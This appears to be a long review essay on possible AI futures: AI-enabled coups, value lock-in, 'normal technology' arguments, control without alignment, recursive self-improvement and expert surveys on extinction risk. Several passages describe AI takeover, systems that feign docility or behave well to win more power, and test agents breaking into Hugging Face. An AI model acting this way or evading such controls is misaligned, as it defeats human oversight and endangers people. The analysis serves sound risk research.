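Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to write and enforce rules against using AI for coups, check AI systems for hidden loyalties, and share their most capable models with several independent groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

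Buying from several suppliers resembles an old defence against coups, in which a ruler divides the armed forces so that no one commander controls them all. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which applies research on coups to computer systems, points out that dividing control helps only if no single coalition can disable every way to recover. Suppose a court can order data centres to close, a supplier can shut down its models, and a second military AI can resist the first. If all three depend on one communications network, whoever controls that network can block all three.

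Sienicki and Sienicki note that sharing capable models more widely makes powerful capabilities harder to monitor, so neither concentrating nor spreading them is automatically safe. A developer could let courts, legislators and outside auditors use its best models without releasing them to everyone, which would address the threat of a coup without giving terrorists the same access.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research finding that democracies now decline more often because elected leaders extend their own powers than because the military seizes control, so the word "coup" can draw attention away from the more common danger. An elected leader could replace independent officials with obedient AI systems one ministry at a time, and might have a legal argument for each replacement.

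### Would the machines stay loyal?

Political scientists have long observed that rulers both need and fear their armies, since an army strong enough to protect a government can also overthrow it. AI gives the state more power, but *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that it also makes the ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. If AI replaces soldiers, the engineers who can retrain it may become a threat to the ruler, as generals were before.

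*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states can't frighten a machine into confessing, and they depend on virtues like loyalty and sacrifice, which machines can only simulate. The technology crosses borders easily and develops in ways that nobody can predict or punish. Automation would also leave these states with many more redundant and angry citizens.

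Much of this argument depends on alignment remaining unsolved. A government whose machines reliably follow orders doesn't need their loyalty, and it may have little to fear from angry citizens. If AI can't be aligned, the dictator may well lose control, but the most likely successor might be the AI rather than a restored parliament. The argument gives good reason to doubt that a dictatorship would be stable, but much less reason to expect that people would be free afterwards.

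### From ten years to indefinite rule

Seizing power does not make it permanent. A dictatorship would also have to survive ordinary threats such as old age, unreliable heirs and rebellion.

Forethought suggests several ways an oppressive regime could become permanent. Stalin ruled until he died in 1953. If he had been able to upload his mind, or train an AI that closely imitated him, he could have stayed in charge indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that ended ageing could also keep a ruler in power indefinitely, though it wouldn't provide copies of him.

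A mortal ruler could make a regime last by designing the next generation to support it. Most new minds after AGI would probably be artificial, and their makers could choose what those minds want. A regime whose citizens were designed to love it would not need secret police, so a permanent dictatorship might look nothing like the surveillance states of fiction. Even without a dictator, parents and companies might give new minds the moral opinions of their own day. Moral progress could then stop, if it depends partly on new generations growing up with fewer fixed opinions.

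People might also learn to edit their own minds. A religious believer could choose to become permanently certain of their faith, whatever the evidence. Members of a political party might do the same to prove their commitment, and social pressure could make the practice common. This would matter in the long run if these people also kept power for a very long time.

None of these technologies has to exist when somebody first takes power. A world government might secure its position for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure another forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether the government can keep power indefinitely depends on how quickly its risk of losing power declines. If that risk is 20% in the first period and halves in each later, longer period, the government has about a 65% chance of never losing power. If the risk stays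 at 20% per period, it has an 11% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and will almost certainly lose power eventually.

Such a ruler could create a world that is anything from tolerable to horrifying. A dictator might hand power back or spend centuries thinking about ethics, but wouldn't need to listen to anyone who disagreed. Forethought also expects people who fight their way to supreme power to be more sadistic and narcissistic than average, which makes very bad outcomes more likely.

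### Past regimes that claimed permanence

Hitler's "thousand-year Reich" lasted twelve years. Sceptics cite many such cases to argue that the effects of nearly everything people do today will "wash out", or fade until the distant future is much the same as it would otherwise have been.

Forethought replies by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but still comes to rest in one slot. The analogy shows that a turbulent past is compatible with a settled future, but it doesn't show that history has anything like the friction that stops the ball. The better reply is that AI could remove many of the things that brought down earlier regimes. Rulers would no longer have to die, machines could detect rebellions early, and better forecasts would prevent many mistakes. If people eventually discovered every important technology, new inventions would also stop upsetting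 the balance of power.

Past regimes didn't have these tools, so their fall is weaker evidence than it first appears. But permanence requires an extremely low rate of failure. A regime with a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling each year would be far more secure than any government in history, yet it would have only about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. For a regime to last millions of years, that annual risk would have to keep shrinking.

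Hanson, who argued against a local intelligence explosion in 2008, doubts that digital minds would keep stable values. His *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* responds to the philosopher William MacAskill, whose 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* made lock-in a central concern. Hanson argues that cities, firms and nations can in principle last for ever, yet their values often change a great deal, and that software "consistently rots" even though it doesn't age.

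The comparison with firms and nations is loose, because they consist of people who leave and die. The comparison with software is more troubling for the theory, because old programs usually fail when their surroundings change, and an AGI's surroundings would change too. Suppose a constitution requires an AGI to protect all persons, and a century later people create digital minds. Reloading the original AGI would produce the same reading every time, but it couldn't recover an answer the founders never had. The AGI would have to either extend their values to a new case or treat the new minds as property because nobody mentioned them.

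New evidence could therefore change what an AGI does without changing its goal. This is a strong objection to the idea that somebody could fix every detail of the future, but a weaker objection to lock-in as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it, because the founders' choice could still rule out most alternatives. The founders could also write down a procedure for revising their values, and the future would then depend on that procedure.

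### Rivals on Earth and elsewhere

More regimes have fallen to competition than to old age, so a permanent order needs some way to deal with rivals. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that the original argument assumes most of the great powers agree to create and arm one institution. That would be close to world peace, which he considers a utopian assumption in a century of worsening climate change. He also criticizes MacAskill for treating technology as the cause of lock-in and neglecting the institutions that preserve a variety of values. MacAskill's example of a time when ideas were still fluid, China's Hundred Schools of Thought, comes from the Warring States period, when the schools flourished and no empire could impose one philosophy.

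Voluntary agreement is unlikely, as Schliesser says, but one country could pull so far ahead that it didn't need anyone's consent. Forethought expects this, because growth during an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Hanson thinks the argument depends on a sudden explosion of this kind, which he has long doubted. This part of the case for a permanent mediocre future relies on the same disputed claim as the older forecasts of utopia or extinction.

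A lasting order without a single winner is possible if defence becomes much easier than attack. Each country could then lock in its own system at home without being conquered. Countries might also sign treaties that AGI enforces on both sides, if each could inspect the other's machines closely enough to know what they would do. In its earlier work, Forethought adds that a country could use AI to bind itself to retaliate against an attack even if retaliating would hurt it. This commitment could keep the peace, but it would be disastrous if the system mistook an accident for an attack.

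Hanson also expects an expanding civilisation from Earth to meet alien rivals in roughly a billion years, so no order here could last for ever. But a billion years of oppression would be about 200,000 times as long as recorded history, so its eventual end hardly matters to anyone deciding whether to prevent it.

Attempts to prevent lock-in could also cause it. MacAskill wants the world to reflect for a long time before making any irreversible choice, and would accept some limits on competition between countries to make time for this. Hanson answers that any authority strong enough to impose such limits could make its own values permanent. MacAskill recognises part of this difficulty and calls it the lock-in paradox, because people would have to lock in some institutions to avoid locking in worse ones. Hanson's warning is a good reason to prefer safeguards that don't need a world authority,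 such as dividing access to AI among several groups.

### Is extinction the only lasting change?

Some people accept that most effects fade over time but make an exception for extinction, because it is permanent. Forethought argues that even extinction may change the distant future less than it seems to. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, it thinks another species would more likely than not develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, it estimates a roughly 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. On those figures, the chance that such an extinction would leave this part of the universe empty is at most about 25%.

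The exception also doesn't cover AI takeover. An AI that disempowered or killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation. Preventing this improves the distant future only if a human civilisation would be better than the AI's and the difference would last. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that anyone who thinks only the survival of civilisation has lasting effects should therefore give up on AI alignment as a way to improve the long-term future.

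This challenges sceptics who worry about AI takeover, because they already accept that who holds power this century could matter for ever. They can reasonably reply that humans and AIs differ far more than two human governments do. But a permanent human dictatorship would then be a smaller version of the same problem, and they would still have to say how much smaller it is.

MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. Forethought estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through causes other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. Because variance is based on squared distances, losing a third of it narrows the typical spread of possible outcomes by only about 18%. On this estimate, most of what determines the future's value would still be undecided in 2100. Both estimates are personal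 judgements, not results from a testable model.

### Early rules that nobody revises

A mediocre future might become permanent even without a dictator. The first rules for something new are often hasty, and people who benefit from them resist changing them. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives three examples: the first global government, the legal status of digital minds and the division of resources in space.

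Space is the clearest case, because distance may make star systems very easy to defend. An attacker would have to hit targets from light-years away, while the defender could surround itself with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If so, the first owners could keep their systems indefinitely. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Later trade might change some holdings, but it would start from that first division.

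The decision could come surprisingly early. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. No industry can capture that much energy yet, but an intelligence explosion might produce one soon after AGI. The people involved could make a permanent choice without intending to, for example while settling a property dispute.

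Early laws that treat digital minds as property could also become permanent. If companies design these minds to be content as property, they would never campaign for better treatment, and their owners would have a financial reason to leave the law alone. Whether this would be a moral disaster depends on whether such minds can have experiences that matter, and lawmakers may have to guess whether they can.

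Values could also become fixed through everyday use of AI. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a loop in which institutions influence users, users influence the AI systems that learn from them, and those systems influence institutions. In the model, values can converge on a consensus that is worse for most or even all groups. The danger grows when a few people have far more connections than everyone else, because their unchanging opinions spread through the whole network. A set of values written by the developer also makes groups more alike, even when people have little influence on one another. These results come from a mathematical model, so they identify a possible process but don't show how strong it is among real users.

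Because outcomes like these could lower the value of the future without ruining it, they form part of MacAskill and Assadi's case against Maxipok. Some of their suggested remedies are meant to improve decisions by preventing any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI, encouraging wide moral debate beforehand, and keeping ideologues and would-be dictators from designing whatever becomes permanent. Others would delay the decisions. Governments could temporarily ban anyone from acquiring resources in space, and could write major treaties that expire unless the parties renew them. A renewal clause is easy to add at the start, when nobody knows who will gain from the rules, but it will be less useful if those who gain from them also control the vote on renewal.

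## Who expects neither catastrophe nor utopia?

Many people who take AI seriously expect civilisation to continue in a form people today would recognise. Their reasons differ. Some think societies need decades to absorb any powerful technology, however fast it improves. Others think AI could be very dangerous, but that luck and imperfect precautions may be enough to prevent catastrophe. Still others expect AI to stop improving before it becomes superintelligent. Evidence against one of these reasons may not weaken the other two.

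### Five worlds

*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, sorts possible AI outcomes into five worlds, three of which lie between the extremes. Its format comes from a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo about open problems in computation.

| World | How far AI goes | What happens to people | What regulation could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Progress soon runs out of steam, as with nuclear power | Work becomes somewhat more productive | Not much, and little need for it |
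| Futurama | AI matters as much as the industrial revolution but remains a tool | Poverty falls, and more people get health care and education | Spread access to AI and stop a slide into AI-Dystopia |
| AI-Dystopia | The same as in Futurama | Surveillance grows, jobs disappear and a tiny elite gets rich | Break up concentrations of power |
| Singularia | AI improves itself without needing people | Benevolent machines provide unlimited abundance | Nothing, except perhaps speed AI up |
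| Paperclipalypse | The same as in Singularia | Everyone dies | Nothing, short of a worldwide ban backed by force |

One commenter noticed that some people who worry about AI are choosing between Futurama and AI-Dystopia, and others between Singularia and Paperclipalypse, which helps explain why the two groups agree on so little. Another wanted to add a world like the one in Hanson's book about copied minds, where everything changes quickly but the result is neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

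Yudkowsky objected to the description of Paperclipalypse as a scenario in which AIs typically have one strong and oddly specific goal. He argued that a mind with thousands of small desires would be just as deadly if a few of them required using up the nearby galaxies. Barak replied that people have learned to preserve other species because nobody can predict what will turn out to be useful, and that AIs would face the same uncertainty. That uncertainty is a reason for an AI to keep some humans alive, but not to leave them in charge.

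Aaronson and Barak gave no probabilities. They suggested concentrating on the worlds other than Paperclipalypse, because ordinary regulation could at best delay that one by a few years. This advice is about where effort might help, and it doesn't make Paperclipalypse any less likely.

AI has since done some of what "Five Worlds of AI" listed under Futurama, including proving hard theorems, and it is still improving quickly. AI-Fizzle therefore looks much less likely than it did in 2023. Paperclipalypse is harder to rule out, because in that world the AIs pretend to be docile tools until they are ready to act. Someone who expects rapid superintelligence can accept that 2026 looks like Futurama and still think it is only a stage on the way to Singularia or Paperclipalypse.

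### Why a new technology takes decades

The best-known case for something like Futurama is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because a new method has to pass through several stages before it has much effect. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's talk of the same name, which is based on the essay.

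| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method | Large language models | Expensive hardware, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the method into products | An AI code editor | Costly errors, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product | Somebody makes a simple app with AI | Old habits, and the time it takes to learn what can go wrong |
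| Diffusion | Use spreads and society adapts to it | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and social norms that have to change |

The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by collecting experience, but this took more than two decades because their mistakes can kill people. Adoption can be slower still. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines.

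AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are most serious. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to spot in advance. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

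Because the stages follow one another, speeding up only the first barely shortens the whole process. Suppose a method takes 2 years to invent, 5 to turn into reliable products and 20 to spread. If AI makes invention ten times as fast, the total falls from 27 years to 25.2. AI might also speed up the later stages, for example by developing the products or advising firms on how to reorganise, but it can't make a legislature vote sooner.

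Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish access from use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but its use accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

They told people who expect rapid superintelligence that 2027 would look much like 2025. So far, the economy has matched that prediction. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agreed with them about jobs. When he wrote in May 2026, American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

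But an ordinary economy is weak evidence against a sudden intelligence explosion, because the local explosion that Yudkowsky described in 2008 could begin in one. The figures are stronger evidence against the expectation that AI would be transforming the whole economy by now.

Other critics object to the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan and Kapoor's view as predicting that machines will gradually, over a few decades, become able to replace people in much of what they do, and argues that nothing about this would be normal. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a more accurate but less effective title.

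### Control without alignment

Slow diffusion would give people time, but they would still have to stay in control. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is quite achievable, because control depends on power rather than intelligence. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power over their surroundings, thanks to their tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, and doubt that it will be meaningfully more capable than people who use it.

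"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, accepts that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. Rather than rely on alignment, they want to stop capable systems from becoming powerful. Organisations can limit a system's access to what its task requires, monitor and audit it, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of control, as factory work now consists largely of supervising machines.

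Narayanan and Kapoor think a system that took its instructions too literally would never get far enough to be dangerous. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would switch it off before anyone let it run a factory. This argument is a good answer to the paperclip story, but it is less convincing against Christiano's influence-seeking systems, which behave well in small jobs in order to get bigger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can use AI to detect it and can examine a system's internal workings.

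Part of their case depends on the prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can forecast, and that good human teams are already close to that limit. People who expect superintelligence reject the prediction. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid superintelligence, replied that evolution had no reason to bring people anywhere near the best possible performance. Forecasting tournaments can test the claim about forecasting, but the claim about persuasion is harder to test because researchers can't ask people to do themselves serious harm.

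Narayanan and Kapoor also deliberately leave out military AI, which matters most in the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, and anything beyond a world with AI far more advanced than today's. They write that they don't know what comes after that. Someone could accept their whole argument and still expect extinction or a near-best future in the long run.

### Faster research inside the laboratories

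AI companies can use a new model as soon as it works, because they don't have to persuade a hospital to adopt it or rebuild a factory around it, and their staff already know how to use it. So AI research, where an intelligence explosion would begin, could speed up even if the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly.

Research at one leading company has already sped up. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a November 2026 report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code. On a simple reading, this help contributed 0.8 of the extra year, and Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years of progress without it. The 80% figure is uncertain, and outsiders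 can't examine it closely because Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

What happens next depends on whether progress keeps speeding up. If it stays at twice the old rate, ten years of progress will take five. If the rate keeps doubling each year, to four and then eight times the old rate, the first three years will bring fourteen years of progress. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) argues that a crude form of self-improvement is already happening and will grow, though it may lead to a superintelligence with very uneven abilities.

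In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) takes what he calls a moderate's view. He accepts that a few companies now have thousands of AI agents working for them at once. But he thinks the competitive culture of San Francisco exaggerates every worry about AI, and he notes that the main risks people warned about in 2023 and 2024 did not materialize when predicted.

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves its own design. That now looks too dismissive, at least about the early stages. More importantly, they argued that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence anyway, because many of the limits on AI are external. An AI can't overcome a shortage of data about the world, or a law against its use, by redesigning itself.

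They also argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it. This is largely true of the benefits, since a new drug helps nobody until patients can take it, but less true of the dangers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was only testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR described in an investigation the following month. Lambert thinks that going from such incidents to extinction "feels very religious", and a break-in is very far from a takeover, but these agents did harm outside OpenAI before it had deployed them.

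In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything rather than slightly off. A reader who is only 70% convinced by them might therefore put much of the other 30% on the extremes, producing a forecast with three peaks.

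### What changed in 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, while announcing a new research organisation. They plot how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles.

Kapoor and colleagues take both AI and the obstacles to its progress seriously. For example, they agree that clinical trials will limit how fast AI can cure diseases, but they then ask how to make the trials faster. They differ from people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, a group that includes many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics. They also differ from people who treat today's professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

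The 2025 essay had already implied that AI was transformative by comparing it to electricity. The main change is in their research priorities. The earlier essay gave self-improvement a few sentences, while measuring progress towards it is now first on their research agenda. They also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and say that institutions need serious reform as well as time.

They still doubt that an explosion is close, because they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. METR's estimate doesn't contradict this, since benchmarks mostly measure checkable tasks.

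If AI did half of all research work instantly but couldn't do the other half, research would go only twice as fast. People who expect rapid superintelligence would answer that AI will soon learn to do the other half. The rejected papers show only what agents could do in 2026, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Resilience is a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Kapoor and colleagues call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. The main alternative is nonproliferation, which means limiting powerful AI to a few people or organisations, for example by requiring licences or banning models that anyone can download.

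Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread. They add that it makes society depend on a few models, so that one flaw could affect everyone. They prefer defences that work whatever the source of an attack. A request to an AI model for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for an advertisement or a fraud, but an email filter can still catch the fraud. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen orders for dangerous sequences.

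Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the economy but not their confidence about safety, and thought AI's dangers might justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. It had never depended on slow diffusion, they explained, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt anything.

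Their evidence comes from computer security. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download the tools. Defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems, so security improved. The transition was rough, though, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. These writers expect another rough transition with AI, and consider schools, hospitals and power grids especially exposed.

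The concession about attackers weakens the rest of their case more than they acknowledge, because a misaligned AI wouldn't need to wait for organisations to change either. They would reply that the same defences work against a misaligned AI. That is plausible if it is about as capable as the defenders' own AI, but not if it is far more capable. They also admit that some of their policies, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

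They describe the American government as bad at passing laws, funding defences and coordinating many agencies, all of which resilience also needs. They argue well that a resilient society is desirable, but give weaker reasons to expect one.

### Luck and imperfect precautions

In *Success without dignity* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, accepts much more of the older fear. He expects a takeoff that is explosive by historical standards, with perhaps only months between AI of roughly human ability and something far more capable. He also thinks ordinary training is likely to produce dangerous systems. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how hopeless the situation is.

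He gives humanity a more than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on existential risk from AI stop growing and discover nothing surprising. The claim is modest, but it contradicts Yudkowsky's near-certainty of failure.

In Karnofsky's hopeful story, developers first get roughly human-level AI to behave well enough. They might train "AI watchdogs" to find faults in other systems, and try hard to provoke bad behaviour before release. Learning from human writing might also give a system the ordinary idea of doing what its supervisor wants. Safe systems would then greatly outnumber dangerous ones and could do much of the remaining safety work. They might find a cheap way to align stronger AI, demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments act, or fix so many security flaws that people can contain very capable systems.

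He discusses three objections: AI may outgrow its supervisors too quickly, dangerous ambitions may come with human-level ability, or a few bad systems may be able to defeat many good ones. He considers each plausible but less than 50% likely. Even so, if each had an independent 40% chance of being real and any one of them was fatal, humanity would have only a 22% chance of survival.

At least one of Karnofsky's reasons for hope has weakened. In 2023 the best models learned mostly by imitating human text, with little training that rewarded results. He thought this helped, because rewarding results can teach a system to deceive, but he guessed that the situation would get worse. By late 2026, according to invertedpassion, leading companies were buying thousands of simulated workplaces where models practise jobs and learn from whether they succeed.

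Karnofsky wants people to work harder on precautions. If the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as precautions improve, the same improvement helps more near the middle than at the bottom. An increase of 1 in log-odds raises a 1% chance to only 2.7%, but a 50% chance to 73%. People who think humanity is at the bottom of the curve tend to look for a miracle. Karnofsky thinks humanity may be nearer the middle, where better security, regulation and public communication all help. He compares society's precautions to a bed net full of holes, which may still prevent malaria.

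His argument is a reason to think survival is more likely, but it gives little indication of what kind of future follows. He thinks that once safe human-level AI is common, almost any outcome is possible, including very good ones. He therefore expects a messy process but not necessarily a middling result.

### AI that stops just short

In *A Medium Scenario*, Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025) describe in detail a "medium" future, in which AI has large effects without becoming superintelligent. They call a future "low" if AI has little effect and "high" if superintelligence brings utopia, dystopia or extinction. In June 2025 they thought it nearly certain that at least a medium future would arrive within five to ten years. Their story runs to 2035 and is meant as an illustration rather than an exact forecast.

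In the story, AI becomes reliable and learns to work for long periods, but its general intelligence stalls slightly below that of a smart person. It can still do most office jobs. American unemployment reaches 6% in the winter of 2026–27 and 25% by the end of 2029, and the government starts paying every adult $1,000 a month. Nobody solves alignment, but no AI is clever enough to take over. By 2035 people live fairly comfortably under an oligarchy of technology companies and spend most of their time on a social network that generates whatever will hold their attention.

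Jobs have so far changed more slowly than in the story, where hiring for office work has fallen by more than two thirds by the autumn of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the healthy job market Thompson described in May of that year. AI research has changed faster than in the story, where AI still can't automate much of it in the spring of 2027. METR found that AI was already speeding up this research considerably in 2026.

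The story's prediction of a ceiling on AI intelligence has not clearly been proven wrong. In the story, models surpass every human on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so success in mathematics is consistent with the prediction. The ceiling applies to difficult new problems whose answers a computer can't check, and for now the rejected research papers are some evidence for it. Someone who expects rapid superintelligence would deny that AI will hit any lasting ceiling near human ability.

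Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues also suggest that the ending could be permanent. They argue that if civilisations usually built superintelligence, some would have spread across the galaxy and people would have seen signs of them. Perhaps most civilisations become comfortable and stay at home. But the lack of signs could equally mean that life or intelligence is extremely rare.

Birth rates give more reason to doubt that the ending would be permanent. By 2035, women in the story have about 0.1 children each on average, so each generation is about a twentieth the size of the last. One reader pointed out that any group that kept having children, perhaps for religious reasons, would grow exponentially. If such a group started as 1% of the population and doubled each generation, it would be a large majority after two generations. In reply, one of the three writers put the chance of a massive fall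 in population at about 70% and expected religious and moral reasons for having children to become rarer but not disappear.

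## Do surveys show that expectations moved?

Surveys show only a small change in how likely people think the best and worst outcomes are. Most AI researchers already gave extinction a low probability in 2016, so their expectations were not split between utopia and extinction to begin with. Safety specialists may have changed their minds more, but nobody has asked them the same question over many years.

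### What AI researchers expect

Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported one of the earliest surveys, from 2012 and 2013, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The experts they asked saw about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Some had attended conferences on machines with general intelligence, so they probably took the idea more seriously than most AI researchers did. The figure also combines "bad" and "extremely bad" outcomes, so it's unclear how much of the experts' worry was about extinction.

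Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, has since surveyed far more people. It asks about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents assume that HLMI will eventually exist, then divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. Because each person gives probabilities for all five, the answers can show whether that person expects one extreme or the other.

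AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at one of two major machine learning conferences for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and 738 replied. Baobao Zhang and colleagues had asked researchers from the same conferences a similar question in a 2019 survey with 524 participants. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the 2019 medians.

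| Long-run impact of HLMI | Median, 2019 | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing | 20% | 10% | 24% |
| On balance good | 27% | 20% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 16% | 15% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 2% | 5% | 14% |

Zhang and colleagues used a different definition of HLMI, so the two years are only roughly comparable.

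The 2022 medians add up to only 60%, because a median is the middle answer and a worried minority can raise the mean without changing the median. If five people put the chance of extinction at 0%, 0%, 5%, 15% and 50%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. The real answers had a similar pattern, with a quarter of respondents giving an extremely bad outcome no chance and 48% giving it at least 10%.

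On average (mean), respondents gave the three intermediate outcomes a combined probability of 61% and the two extremes 38%, with the missing 1% due to rounding. They gave the two bad outcomes a combined 31%, close to the estimate from the experts Müller and Bostrom had surveyed a decade earlier.

### The change from 2022 to 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and invited authors from six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the later journal article, reports that 2,778 people took part, 15% of those invited. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The mean for an extremely good outcome also fell slightly, while the medians held steady.

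The average respondent moved some probability from both extremes to the middle, while also expecting HLMI much sooner, with a 50% chance by 2047 instead of 2060.

This is the most direct survey evidence of a move towards intermediate outcomes, but answers to another question in the same surveys cast doubt on it. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and the median was 5% both times. Only 149 people answered this question in 2022, so the difference between the years is uncertain by nearly four percentage points either way, but a fall of five points is unlikely.

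The answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. A different group of respondents estimated the chance that humans lose control of AI and that this causes extinction or disempowerment. Their median was 10%, higher than the median for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, even though loss of control is only one way it could happen. The difference may be due to chance, or people may find a specific story more convincing than a general possibility.

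Another oddity is that respondents in 2023 gave extinction or severe disempowerment a mean probability of 16%, but gave all extremely bad outcomes together only 9%. Some may have considered permanent disempowerment merely "on balance bad". If so, the middle of AI Impacts' scale includes some futures that Bostrom would call existential catastrophes.

The change since 2016 is clearer in researchers' expectations of extremely good outcomes than of extremely bad ones. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later surveys, while the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three.

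### Were AI researchers ever bimodal?

As a group, the respondents did not see utopia and extinction as the only likely outcomes, at least from 2016 onwards. The median probability they gave an extremely bad outcome was 5% in each survey, so at least half of them gave it 5% or less. Someone who thinks AI is about equally likely to lead to extinction or a near-best future, with little chance of anything else, would give extinction something like 45%. In 2023 only one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome 25% or more, so at most a tenth of them can have held that view.

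Many researchers took both extremes seriously without thinking either likely. In 2023, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of those who considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of those who considered bad outcomes more likely gave extremely good ones at least 5%.

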